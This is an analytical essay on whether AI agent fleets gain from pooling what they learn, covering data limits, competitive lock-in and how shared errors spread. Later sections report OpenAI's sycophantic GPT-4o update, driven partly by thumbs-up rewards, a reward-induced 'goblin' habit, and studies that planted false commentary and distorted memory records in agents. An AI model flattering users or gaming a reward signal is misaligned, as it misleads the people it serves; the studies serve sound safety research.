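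But the size of a message can be very different from how much its recipient learns. Every copy already has the old weights. The new weights are what the training procedure produces from the old weights and some data *D*, so a copy that had *D* could compute the update for itself. For a fixed procedure, including any random numbers it uses, this means

*H*(θ_new | θ_old) ≤ *H*(*D*),

where *H* is the average number of bits needed to describe something. An update can't tell the other copies more than the data behind it would.

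If a booking agent's session runs to 50,000 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, then each token holds at most log₂(100,000), or 16.6, bits, and the session holds at most about 830,000 bits. Training on the session may change all of the model's trillion weights, but those changes together carry at most that much new information. The true figure is lower because the model could have predicted much of the text. Even at that maximum, it would take about 1.2 million such sessions to supply a trillion bits, or one bit per weight.

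People can also share whole books. By Hinton's figure, a book of 10,000 sentences holds about a million bits, slightly more than the session. But an expert can't write down most of what they know, and a reader may need years of practice to use what is written.

Digital copies can share what they learn more easily than people can. Software can record a whole session, including steps that a person would never think to mention, and developers can train the model directly on that record. After one training run, 100,000 instances can load the same updated file, whereas each new radiologist needs years of training.

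### Cases too rare for one worker

Suppose a situation, such as a customs hold that needs an unusual form, comes up once in 100,000 tasks. An instance that does 100 tasks a day would encounter it once every 1,000 days on average. A fleet of 100,000 such instances does 10 million tasks a day and would encounter it about 100 times a day.

Solving one such case hardly matters, since it affects only one task in 100,000, but a job may contain many of them. If 1,000 different situations are each this rare, together they make up 1% of all tasks. A single instance would meet only about 31% of them in its first year, while the fleet would probably meet all of them on the first day. Similarly, in Hinton's comparison, a doctor with 1,000 patients will almost certainly never see a disease that affects one person in a million, but a doctor with 100 million would expect about 100 cases.

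These gains matter most for a model that is already reliable. If it fails 20% of tasks, learning every rare case would reduce that to 19% at best. If it fails 1.5%, the same lessons could remove two-thirds of its failures. These figures also depend on an instance recognising the situation, finding out what worked and getting the lesson to the others, which averaging weights does badly.

### Ten times the experience for half the errors

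Each additional amount of experience usually helps less than the last. Patel raises this objection to his own argument. He says the first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a great deal, the next 1,000 would learn less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the other 999,999 had missed. He suspects that the benefit follows a power law in the number of instances. The error rate would then be proportional to *E*^(−*a*), where *E* is the amount of experience and *a* is a positive constant.

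Nobody has measured *a* for a deployed fleet, so the values below are only illustrative. They show how much of the original error rate would remain.

| Increase in experience | *a* = 0.1 | *a* = 0.3 | *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 79% | 50% | 32% |
| 1,000 times | 50% | 13% | 3% |
| 100,000 times | 32% | 3% | 0.3% |

With an exponent of 0.3, a thousandfold increase cuts errors about eightfold, which can be very valuable in long tasks. If an agent must get 100 steps right and fails each one 1% of the time, it finishes 37% of its tasks. Cutting the failure rate per step eightfold raises that to 88%.

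Each halving of errors requires ten times as much experience, however, so the effect depends heavily on how much experience the model already has. If its training was equivalent to a billion tasks in some line of work and the fleet adds 10 million tasks a day, its experience would double after 100 days, but its errors would fall by only 19%. If its training was equivalent to just 10 million tasks, errors would halve in nine days, but the next halving would take another 90 days and the one after that 900. Pooled deployment should therefore help most in work that training barely covered.

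Growing use could offset this slowdown, since people give more work to a better model. With an exponent of 0.3, each halving of errors would have to increase the number of daily tasks tenfold for the next halving to take the same time. Progress would speed up only if use grew more than that. This could happen for a while in a new market, but few jobs contain enough work for use to grow tenfold repeatedly.

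*FLEX* (2025) provides some small-scale evidence of a predictable relationship between the size of an agent's library of written experience and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These problems are short, similar and easy to mark, so the result can't be used to estimate how strongly accuracy would depend on library size in consulting or medicine.

### Missing feedback, overlap and local knowledge

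A fleet can learn only from tasks whose results it can judge. A booking agent sees immediately when a date is rejected, but an agent that helps to choose a new employee may never learn how well that person performed. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that most valuable work lacks the detailed public record that programming has. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," he writes, meaning a round of venture funding. Even in programming, automatic scores are a poor substitute for human review. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test of software repairs.

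Adding instances doesn't make up for missing feedback, because even 100,000 sessions are hard to learn from if their results are unknown. *Learning on the Job* gives an idea of how much good feedback helps. Without memory, Mistral Large never solved 84 of the tasks. It solved 5 of them with notes based on its own experience and 22 with notes based on instruction.

In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replies that the gap between AI and people here is one of degree. He thinks models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but are improving at both. A reader commenting on Patel's December essay adds that a large group of agents could teach themselves by working out from customers' complaints which skill was missing, building practice tasks and collecting data. They might need 1,000 times as much data as a person, but 10,000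 copies working at once could gather it in a tenth of the time. The reader says this wouldn't teach them to win a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

The tenfold speed-up depends on the copies learning different things, but in practice much of their experience would overlap. If each instance does 100 tasks a day, 1,000 instances will together meet a one-in-100,000 situation once a day on average, and a million instances will meet a one-in-100-million situation just as often. The extra 999,000 instances therefore help most in work where much of the difficulty comes from situations between those two frequencies. That may be true of medicine or of keeping a large computer system running, but it's probably less true of routine freight bookings. Sutskever had a similar doubt about research. When Patel asked what a million copies of him would achieve, Sutskever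 expected diminishing returns, because people who think differently add more than identical ones. Patel's best reply is that the copies would work in many different jobs, and an accountant's experience overlaps little with a surgeon's.

Some knowledge is useful only where an instance learned it. Patel describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher said a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel objected that the answer depends on how her laboratory prepares its slides, and that building a training process for every small judgment of this kind wouldn't be worthwhile. A person picks them up while working. Other laboratories' experience would be of limited help with her slides, but practice in many laboratories might teach a model to learn a new one's conventions from fewer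 examples. Pooling would then improve the model's ability to learn, which is worth much more than any one convention.

### Merging and waiting

Patel's argument also depends on a reliable way to combine what the copies learn. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), he accepts that pooling separately updated weights "may be technically more challenging" than updating the weights for one user, but he expects developers to solve this eventually.

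A developer with permission to use its customers' sessions can avoid merging by pooling the records and training once, as Cursor does. According to a commenter on Patel's essay, developers in *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, make progress in a similar way, retraining every month and then every week before they find something better. A developer can start this way without a breakthrough, but it has to choose what to train on. According to *Physical AI*, as experience accumulates, the main difficulty shifts from collecting more of it to identifying which experiences are worth learning from.

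Combining lessons can't make the outside world respond faster. Suppose agents negotiate year-long contracts with carriers, and it takes the full year to learn whether a contract was good. A fleet can negotiate 100,000 contracts at once, but in three years it gets only three rounds of results. Unlike a single negotiator, it can try many approaches in each round. That helps a great deal if the best approach is among those it tries, and much less if each improvement depends on the previous year's result.

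Reed thinks simulation can't remove the wait, because some of the information doesn't exist until people act. Customers reveal what they want by what they buy, and a simulator can't supply that information in advance. He compares this to playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, but within minutes of the start his plan has almost no predictive value.

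Reed and Patel reach different conclusions, but both expect capability outside programming to come largely from deployment. Reed concludes that this will make progress slow and expensive. Patel also says he doesn't expect runaway gains for the first developer, because continual learning will probably arrive in stages, with human-level learning perhaps 5 to 10 years after the first versions. His "explosion" is best read as a claim about what becomes possible after that.

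### Could written notes do the same job?

Patel thinks text isn't enough for instances to pass on what they learn. If it were, they could share lessons within minutes, without any merging or retraining. He imagines a series of beginners who each try to play the saxophone once, then add to the notes on what went wrong for the next student. He argues that no text would let any of them play well at the first attempt, however many students had contributed to it.

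Mowshowitz answered an earlier version of this example in 2025. He pointed out that a model can read hundreds of thousands of tokens before it begins, look up far more, and write software to do what it can't do itself. He thought that with enough work he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone. He was also less troubled than Patel that the coding assistant Claude Code sometimes undid a hard-won improvement after summarizing its context, because the summary had left out the reason for the improvement. Mowshowitz suggested writing the reason in a code comment, where the assistant would see it before making a change.

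*Prosaic Continual Learning* makes the broader case that short memories, detailed documentation and long contexts can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. It blames the present weakness of notes partly on the difficulty of writing them, since a model has to guess what a fresh instance won't know. It proposes to train this skill directly:

1. One instance finishes a task and writes notes.
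2. New instances use the notes on the same task, similar tasks and unrelated ones.
3. The reward is their combined performance, minus a penalty for long notes.

The unrelated tasks are there to teach the model when to ignore a note. The essay offers this as an untested sketch.

The essay also concedes that while the weights are frozen, a model's general intelligence would improve only when the next version came out. It argues that this is good enough because developers release new versions every few months.

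The remaining disagreement is about how much of a job a worker could write down. At the wholesaler, an agent can record date formats, contacts and customers' delivery rules, but it would be harder to write down how to tell from a phone call that a carrier is about to miss a deadline. In *Learning on the Job*, Mistral Large failed 62 of the 84 hard tasks even with the notes from instruction, which suggests that notes have limits. It also kept only 65% of the solutions it had gained from instruction, against 88% of those gained from its own experience. But a stronger model might write and use notes much better.

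Notes are also cheaper than custom weights for small customers. Patel estimates that a model such as DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when one set of weights is producing more than 2,400 pieces of text at once. A large company could run enough agents to use its own weights efficiently, but an individual with custom weights might need over 100 times as much computing per task. Most people would therefore get notes, plus whatever the developer had trained into the shared weights.

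### Anthropic's doubled pace

Progress has already sped up at Anthropic, apparently for a reason other than pooled experience. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined the company's research for eleven weeks and concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that its models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, although AP (2026) reported simply that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

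METR combined scores from many benchmarks and estimated that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the released models alone could fit a single jump followed by the old pace, and that the faster trend is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

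METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI help with research. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Outsiders can't check the attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that researchers would have to work roughly ten times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Suppose that growth in computing and better methods each used to supply half of all progress. If computing keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Finding better methods also takes computing for experiments.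 If labour and computing matter equally, tripling the pace through labour alone takes 3², or nine, times as much labour. Allowing for ideas becoming harder to find brings Cotra's estimate to roughly ten times.

None of this measures pooled experience from deployment. The models are helping researchers find better methods, and Patel's claim is about what would happen if methods stopped improving. METR's estimate leaves about 20% of the acceleration to other causes, but that share isn't an estimate of what customers' sessions contributed. Its public report gives no separate figures for the stages of training, so any such contribution could be hidden in the total. Anthropic's own researchers are also users, and if the company trains on their sessions, the effect of pooled experience would be mixed with the effect of models helping research.

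Faster research could still bring Patel's scenario closer. If Sutskever's 5 to 20 years assumed the old pace of progress, and the doubled pace applied to this problem too, the wait would be about half as long. The second assumption is a large one, because METR's measure uses tasks with clear answers, and learning on the job often involves tasks without them.

### What would show that pooling was responsible?

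A developer could test the effect directly by training three copies of one checkpoint with the same method and amount of computing. The first would learn from sessions pooled from 1,000 customers, the second from the same number of sessions with only ten customers, and the third from the same number of simulated sessions. The developer would then test all three on later work from customers who had contributed no sessions. If both copies trained on real sessions did better than the one trained on simulated sessions, they learned something from real work that simulation didn't provide. If the copy trained on sessions from 1,000 customers also did better than the copy trained on sessions from ten, the variety of customers mattered too.

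The test should include situations that only one contributor had met, because covering them is an expected benefit of a large fleet. The average score could rise even if rare lessons were lost, as one agent's maze skills were in the federated training experiments.

Evidence for an explosion in capability would have to come from many rounds of training. The developer would keep its training method fixed, deploy each new checkpoint, train on the resulting sessions and measure the gain on the same kind of outside work each time. If use stays steady and improvement follows a power law, the gains should shrink from round to round. Gains that stayed level or grew would support Patel's stronger claim. Cursor has run its loop often enough to plot the gains from each round, at least for programming, but its published results for Composer come from a single A/B test.

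People outside the companies could look for the effects of pooling by comparing a model's progress across fields. Developers can train models in programming and mathematics on their own machines, so rapid improvement there is weak evidence that pooling helped. The evidence would be stronger if a model improved quickly at freight booking or insurance claims soon after many firms in those trades began sharing their sessions, while a similar model without those sessions did not.

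## Does pooled experience give the leading developer a lasting advantage?

If pooled sessions did make a model much better, its developer might attract more customers, and so collect more sessions to learn from, until a rival with fewer customers could never catch up. In his August 2026 essay *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel argues that the returns to being ahead will grow once deployment becomes part of training.

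### Patel's predictions

Developers would then feel pressure to release their strongest models sooner. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but didn't release it to the public until June. Patel argues that a developer that waited this long would give up four months of learning, during which a competitor with a slightly worse model could improve by working for customers. The loss might be smaller, because Anthropic's own staff were using Mythos in the meantime. But releasing a model early also gives rivals an earlier chance to copy its answers.

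Patel also expects it to become harder for customers to switch developers. Today a programmer can start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code. If a model had spent months learning how a company works, replacing it would be like replacing an experienced employee with an untrained one. Developers could then charge much more than their costs.

Businesses will expect this and try to avoid it, so Patel thinks developers will offer them incentives to accept. A developer might give discounts to customers who allow training on their sessions, especially sessions of difficult and valuable work, and might withhold its best models from customers who don't. Either would be a big change from current terms, which exclude most business sessions from training by default.

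### Learning across users and within one user

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) separates two kinds of learning that Patel's predictions combine. In across-user learning, data from each customer improves the product for everyone. Google Maps does this when it uses data from drivers' phones to improve its traffic predictions, and so does a developer that trains shared weights on pooled sessions. In within-user learning, a customer's data improves the product only for that customer, as when a Nest thermostat learns when a household likes the heating on, or an agent keeps private notes on a wholesaler's carriers.

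In their model, two firms compete on price in every period, and the value of firm *i*'s product to a customer is

*s*ᵢ + *f*ᵢ(*N*ᵢ).

Here *s*ᵢ is the product's value without learning, *N*ᵢ is the firm's experience, and *f*ᵢ is the value this experience adds, which has an upper limit. With across-user learning, *N*ᵢ counts everyone the firm has served. The firm that wins the customers in one period has more data in the next, so it keeps winning them. With within-user learning, *N*ᵢ counts only how often the firm has served that customer. Existing customers lose this added value if they leave, but a new customer gets no benefit from the firm's experience with others.

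A firm with more data can still lose to one that learns faster. Suppose two developers with equal costs compete for two years, and all customers choose the same one. The incumbent's service is worth $100 a year to each customer, and would be worth $102 in the second year if it kept them. The entrant's is worth only $90, but would be worth $130 after a year of use. If the entrant wins the first year, its service will be worth $30 more than the incumbent's in the second. It can then charge $30 above cost, so it can afford to lose up to $30 per customer in the first year. The incumbent can afford to lose only $12, because that is the most it could earn per customer in the second year. The entrant can win by charging $22 below cost, which makes its $90 service as good a deal as the incumbent's $100 service at $12 below cost. This leaves the entrant with a profit of $8 per customer over the two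 years.

Under this model, we would therefore expect discounts like the ones Patel predicts. But competition for experience uses up much of the profit the experience brings, $22 of the $30 in this example. The entrant also needs investors to cover its first-year losses.

The model also gives a reason to doubt Patel's high margins. Other things being equal, the winning firm earns less from within-user learning than from across-user learning. A customer who expects to become dependent on one supplier benefits from having a strong alternative later, so the winner has to offer a lower price to attract them. This assumes customers look ahead, which large companies probably do better than individuals.

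Lock-in also depends on where the lessons are stored. Since agents built on different models can use the same notes, a wholesaler that can export its agents' notes could take much of their experience to another developer. It couldn't do that with lessons trained into custom weights that only the first developer can run.

Learning about each user and learning across users give the leading developer the largest advantage when combined. Existing customers would lose what the service has learned about them if they left, and new customers have a reason to join the service they expect others to use, because it will improve faster. Learning about each user may also strengthen learning across users. *Complementarities in learning from data* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2023) found that, in Yahoo's search records, more data on each user made learning across users more efficient.

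### What search engines gain from more use

Search engines have learned from their users for decades by recording which results people click and using those clicks to rank results for later searches. Researchers can't measure how much this helps just by comparing popular searches with rare ones, because popular searches may be easier to answer anyway.

*Scale Effects in Web Search*, by He, Kannan and colleagues, avoided this problem by following new searches. The team, most of whom worked at Microsoft, used logs of hundreds of billions of searches on two engines. They picked roughly 8,000 queries on one engine and 10,000 on the other that had been rare for three months and then received 1,000 to 2,000 clicks over the year. As each query gained its first 1,000 clicks, its click-through rate, a common measure of whether the results were useful, rose by about two percentage points. About 98%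 of clicks went to pages the engine already knew, so the gain came from better ranking rather than from new pages. The gain may be larger than it sounds, because if a new competitor could reach 60% without any history and the established engines were at 70%, two points would be a fifth of the gap.

*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Cliqz, a small German search engine. Cliqz answered the same 5,000 queries with 12 different amounts of its click data, from 0.1% to all of it, using the same algorithm each time. People who didn't know where the results came from then rated a sample of them. For popular queries, quality levelled off at about 20% of the data, and Cliqz's results were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic, quality was much lower and was still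 rising when Cliqz used all its data. The experiment can't show whether Cliqz would have matched Google on rare queries with enough data, since Google may also have had a better algorithm.

Studies of other kinds of prediction also find diminishing returns. Klein and colleagues cite Bajari and co-authors (2019), who found that forecasts from Amazon's data became more accurate as the data covered a longer period, but by smaller and smaller amounts. They also cite a randomised trial at a smaller Chinese search engine that had been using the market leader's data. When it lost access, clicks on its search suggestions fell by 4.6%.

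Applied to AI agents, these results suggest that a developer with a fifth of the leader's customers could match it on common tasks but still do worse on unusual ones. That fits the earlier argument that a large fleet's main benefit is encountering cases too rare for one worker to encounter. But a language model can often handle an unfamiliar request by reasoning from similar ones, so it may need less direct experience than a search engine.

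Better results also don't necessarily bring more customers. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) estimated from Bing's logs that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate on new queries from 23.5% to 24.8%. They consider this estimate more speculative than the rest of their study. The rest was a field experiment with 2,354 people, 96% of whom mostly used Google at the start. When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine, 1.2% switched to Bing. When they paid people to use Bing for two weeks, 33% of those who accepted kept it afterwards. Reversing the order of Bing's results had no clear effect on how many people used it.

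Much of Google's market share seems to come from people never having tried an alternative. A leading AI developer could likewise keep its customers through habit, even if its model learned very little from their sessions. Its market share alone would therefore be poor evidence of a data flywheel, in which user data improves the model and the better model attracts more users.

### Would the lead grow?

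Allcott and colleagues found that Bing's click-through rate rose with the logarithm of the number of past searches. If quality rises this way, each doubling of experience improves it by the same amount, so the quality gap between two firms depends only on the ratio of their experience. A leader that always has four times as much experience as its rival therefore keeps the same lead in quality.

The rival's delay can grow even when the difference in quality doesn't. If both firms gather experience at steady rates, with the leader gathering it four times as fast, the rival needs four years to learn what the leader learned in one, and eight years to learn what the leader learned in two. If each firm's total experience instead doubles every six months, the delay stays at one year. For the lead in quality to grow, as Patel expects, the better model's share of use would have to keep rising, so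 that the leader went from four times the rival's experience to eight times and then sixteen.

The delay is easier to observe than the amount of experience. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, took to match the best public closed models on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

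The delay has not grown steadily. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, and, in 2026, 95 days for Kimi K3 and then 64 days for K3.1 Pro. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when it was released in December. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and puts the average delay since January 2026 at four months.

This is fairly good evidence that usage data hasn't yet been decisive. People can run an open model on their own machines without sending any sessions to its developer, so developers of open models should suffer most if usage data gives the leader a strong advantage. But benchmarks may understate the gap between open and closed models. An earlier comparison of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on tests whose questions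 were private. Closed developers may also have stronger models that they haven't released. If a company had already used its best model internally for four months, as Anthropic did with Mythos, a public gap of three months would mean a real gap of about seven.

Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls it surprising that the closed developers' lead did not grow, given how much more computing power they have. It predicts that they will pull ahead in everyday professional work, where they may be able to train directly on users' feedback. Benchmarks cover this kind of work poorly, so a lead there could grow for some time before appearing in figures like Raschka's.

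The company with the most useful sessions may also not be the one that trained the original model. Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and now improves Composer with its own users' sessions. If more companies with popular products do this, the benefit of experience would spread among them instead of going to one leading developer.

### Copying what a rival has learned

Even without customers of its own, a rival can get some of the leader's experience through distillation, by training its own model on the leader's model's answers to many questions. This can be cheap. Claude Opus 5.5 costs about $20 per million tokens of output, twice the price of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). At that price, a billion tokens of Claude's answers would cost roughly $20,000, plus the cost of the questions and the training.

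Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the open models' progress comes from distillation. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, points out that Moonshot released K3.1 Pro after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation, and takes this as evidence that Chinese models don't depend entirely on it. The timing is only weak evidence, because a company could have collected answers before the defences improved. Moonshot attributes the earlier K3 to its own design work. According to Interconnects, distillation helps, but restricting it wouldn't decide who stays ahead.

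Distillation also copies some lessons much better than others. A rival will pick up general habits from almost any large set of answers, but it would have to ask about an unusual kind of customs hold to copy what the leader's model has learned about it. Rare cases are therefore the hardest to copy, and the Cliqz experiment suggests that they are also where extra use matters most. A rival cannot get the leader's private notes about a customer unless the customer hands them over.

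In his December 2025 essay, Patel was sceptical that leads would last. He noted that earlier supposed flywheels, including people's use of chatbots, had done very little to reduce competition, and suggested that hiring, rumours and reverse engineering had spread each company's advances. ChatGPT had far more users than Claude for years, yet Claude models now lead Raschka's index. A reader who quotes the essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site replies that progress so far has come from data and methods available to everyone, and that this could change once AI systems do research as well as a typical human researcher. Chatbot use may also have given little advantage because chat histories were never very useful for training, in which case records of completed work might give a larger one.

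### What would have to be true for the advantage to last

Experience from deployment would give the leading developer a lasting advantage only if it mattered more than it does now, relative to computing power and better training methods. Composer's large published gains came mostly from conventional training, and a rival that is better at such training can make up for having fewer customers.

The extra experience would also have to remain valuable at the leader's scale. In *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright contrast thermostats with systems that help drivers avoid collisions. Thermostats learn a household's habits so quickly that Nest soon faced strong competitors. A collision-avoidance system might reach 90% accuracy after a moderate amount of driving and need far more to reach 99.99%, but the added accuracy is worth a great deal because lives depend on it. Medicine and insurance may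 be more like driving in this respect than routine freight booking is.

For pooled experience to give a developer a lasting lead, the lessons would have to stay true long enough to accumulate. Knowing thousands of carriers' date formats gives no such lead if the carriers keep changing them. Knowledge of how to handle a rare emergency probably stays useful much longer.

Pooled experience would give the leading developer a lasting advantage only if rivals had no good substitute for its data. Such an advantage can disappear, as it did in speech recognition. Users once had to train programs such as Dragon to recognise their voices, and the programs improved with use. Researchers then developed systems that learned from existing collections of recordings and could understand a new speaker with little or no training, so many companies could offer the service. Similarly, a developer whose lead comes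 from customers' sessions could lose it if rivals could train their models in better simulated workplaces.

Finally, customers would have to let the developer pool what it learns from them. Patel suggests that developers might withhold their best models from customers who refuse. That threat is weak while the alternatives are only a few months behind, because those customers can use one of them instead. Refusing would be much harder if the gap grew to several years.

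## How does a wrong lesson spread through a fleet?

Customers who pool what their agents learn also share the mistakes. A wrong lesson in a private context spoils one user's work, but in a shared store or in the weights it can make thousands of instances fail in the same way at the same time.

### The same average, a different worst case

Suppose 10,000 instances each do one task, and each has an independent 1% chance of getting it wrong. About 100 will fail, give or take 10, since the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99). Now suppose all 10,000 rely on one shared lesson that has a 1% chance of being wrong. Usually none fail, but one time in 100 they all do. The average is still 100 failures, but the standard deviation rises to about 995.

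The wholesaler's staff can phone carriers to fix a few bad bookings each morning, but they can't fix every booking at once. Second opinions also become less useful when instances share a lesson. Two independent instances that each miss an error 1% of the time will both miss it once in 10,000 cases, but if both rely on the same lesson, they will both miss it once in 100.

Most real cases lie somewhere between these extremes. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for them. If σ² is the variance of one agent's error and ρ is the average correlation between two agents' errors, the variance of the average error of *N* agents is

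(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as the number of agents grows, but the second doesn't. In the example above, a correlation of only 0.01 would raise the standard deviation from 10 failures to 100.

Instances of one model have the same blind spots, so their errors are correlated even before they share any lessons. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls the result "monoculture collapse". Using several different models helps only partly. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and estimated that even an unlimited number of such models would keep about half of a single model's variance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that different models share errors, especially larger models and those from the same company.

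Correlation does no harm when the shared information is right. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, prices followed an asset's true value more closely as AI traders replaced random ones. The researchers then used false commentary to tell every AI trader that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and that it should trade on a lower one. In markets with only AI traders, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. This was a harsh test, because the commentary was unanimous and appeared in every round.

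### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and the problem arose because OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation. The model update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and feedback, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that isolated each change's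 effect on sycophancy, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. The user trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward. A model that had learned to please people would do well on both.

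The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation, and this quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, could block a release even if users rated the model well. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers and long-term satisfaction, and to try some updates on volunteers first. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle.

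### A habit that took months to trace

The flattery was obvious within days, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a less conspicuous habit that lasted much longer. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI's staff noticed but weren't alarmed, and they found the cause only after GPT-5.4 used the word even more.

ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality that produced 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, almost 80 times the rate per response elsewhere. OpenAI's reward for this personality tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, but during training the habit grew by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. Some of the model's answers then became training examples, which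 reinforced the habit.

OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then it had already started training GPT-5.5, which also mentioned goblins unusually often. These mentions were harmless and easy to count. A slight bias in medical or financial advice could spread the same way, but it would be harder to detect because no single odd word would reveal it.

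### How a store repeats its own mistakes

A memory store can reinforce an error without any change to the model's weights. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents that look up similar past tasks and use them as examples. The more closely a past task resembled the new one, the more the agent's answer resembled the stored answer, an effect the paper calls experience-following. This helps when the stored answer is right, but when it is wrong, the agent is likely to repeat the mistake. If the system then saves the result, the next agent may find two bad examples instead of one.

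A simple model shows how far this can go. Suppose an agent reads one record before each task. It fails with probability *e* if the record is correct and *f* if the record is wrong. If the system saves every result, the share of wrong records settles at

*x* = *e* / (1 − *f* + *e*).

If *e* is 10% and *f* is 60%, then 20% of the store ends up wrong. If *f* is 90%, because the agent nearly always copies, then 50% ends up wrong. If a check rejects 80% of the wrong results and none of the right ones, the agent fails only about 12% of the time even with *f* at 90%, close to its 10% failure rate with a perfect store.

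Xiong and colleagues compared different rules for what to save, with these success rates:

| What the system added to the store | Questions about health records | Driving | Detecting network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| Every result | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Results that an AI judge approved | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| Results that passed a comparison with the correct answer | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

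Saving everything was worse than saving nothing for two of the agents and made little difference for the third. The AI judge helped a great deal with health records but not with driving, where adding nothing to the store worked better. The last rule did best throughout, but it needs an answer key, like the sorting in the ShareMem tests.

When the system judged results against the correct answers, deleting records that had led to poor results raised success by another 0.9 to 4.3 points. When it relied on the AI judge, deletion lowered success by 3 points in driving and almost 8 in detecting attacks. The judging errors that let bad records in may also cause good ones to be deleted.

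One wrong lesson can affect several tasks. *Hippo* (2026) describes an agent that had to list the code repositories with more than 100 stars to which a user had contributed. There were none, and the system stored a lesson to answer "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. The agent then answered "N/A" to three related questions that did have answers, failing each in all eight attempts. After the developers changed how the system wrote lessons, the new lesson was to sort the projects and check their star counts, and all 24 attempts succeeded.

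Errors like this are hard to trace because the agent seems to have evidence for its answer. In *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers planted errors in an agent's memory. Distorted values raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points, and the agent quoted the distorted record in 97% of those answers. A model that looked for the cause without feedback found nothing wrong in two-thirds of these cases.

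### Why deleting the lesson may not be enough

Suppose the wholesaler's agents read the false note that a carrier refuses Monday pickups, and book Tuesdays instead. When someone deletes the note, the memory store still holds hundreds of successful Tuesday bookings and hardly any Monday ones. A model that summarises those records may again produce a note that Mondays don't work.

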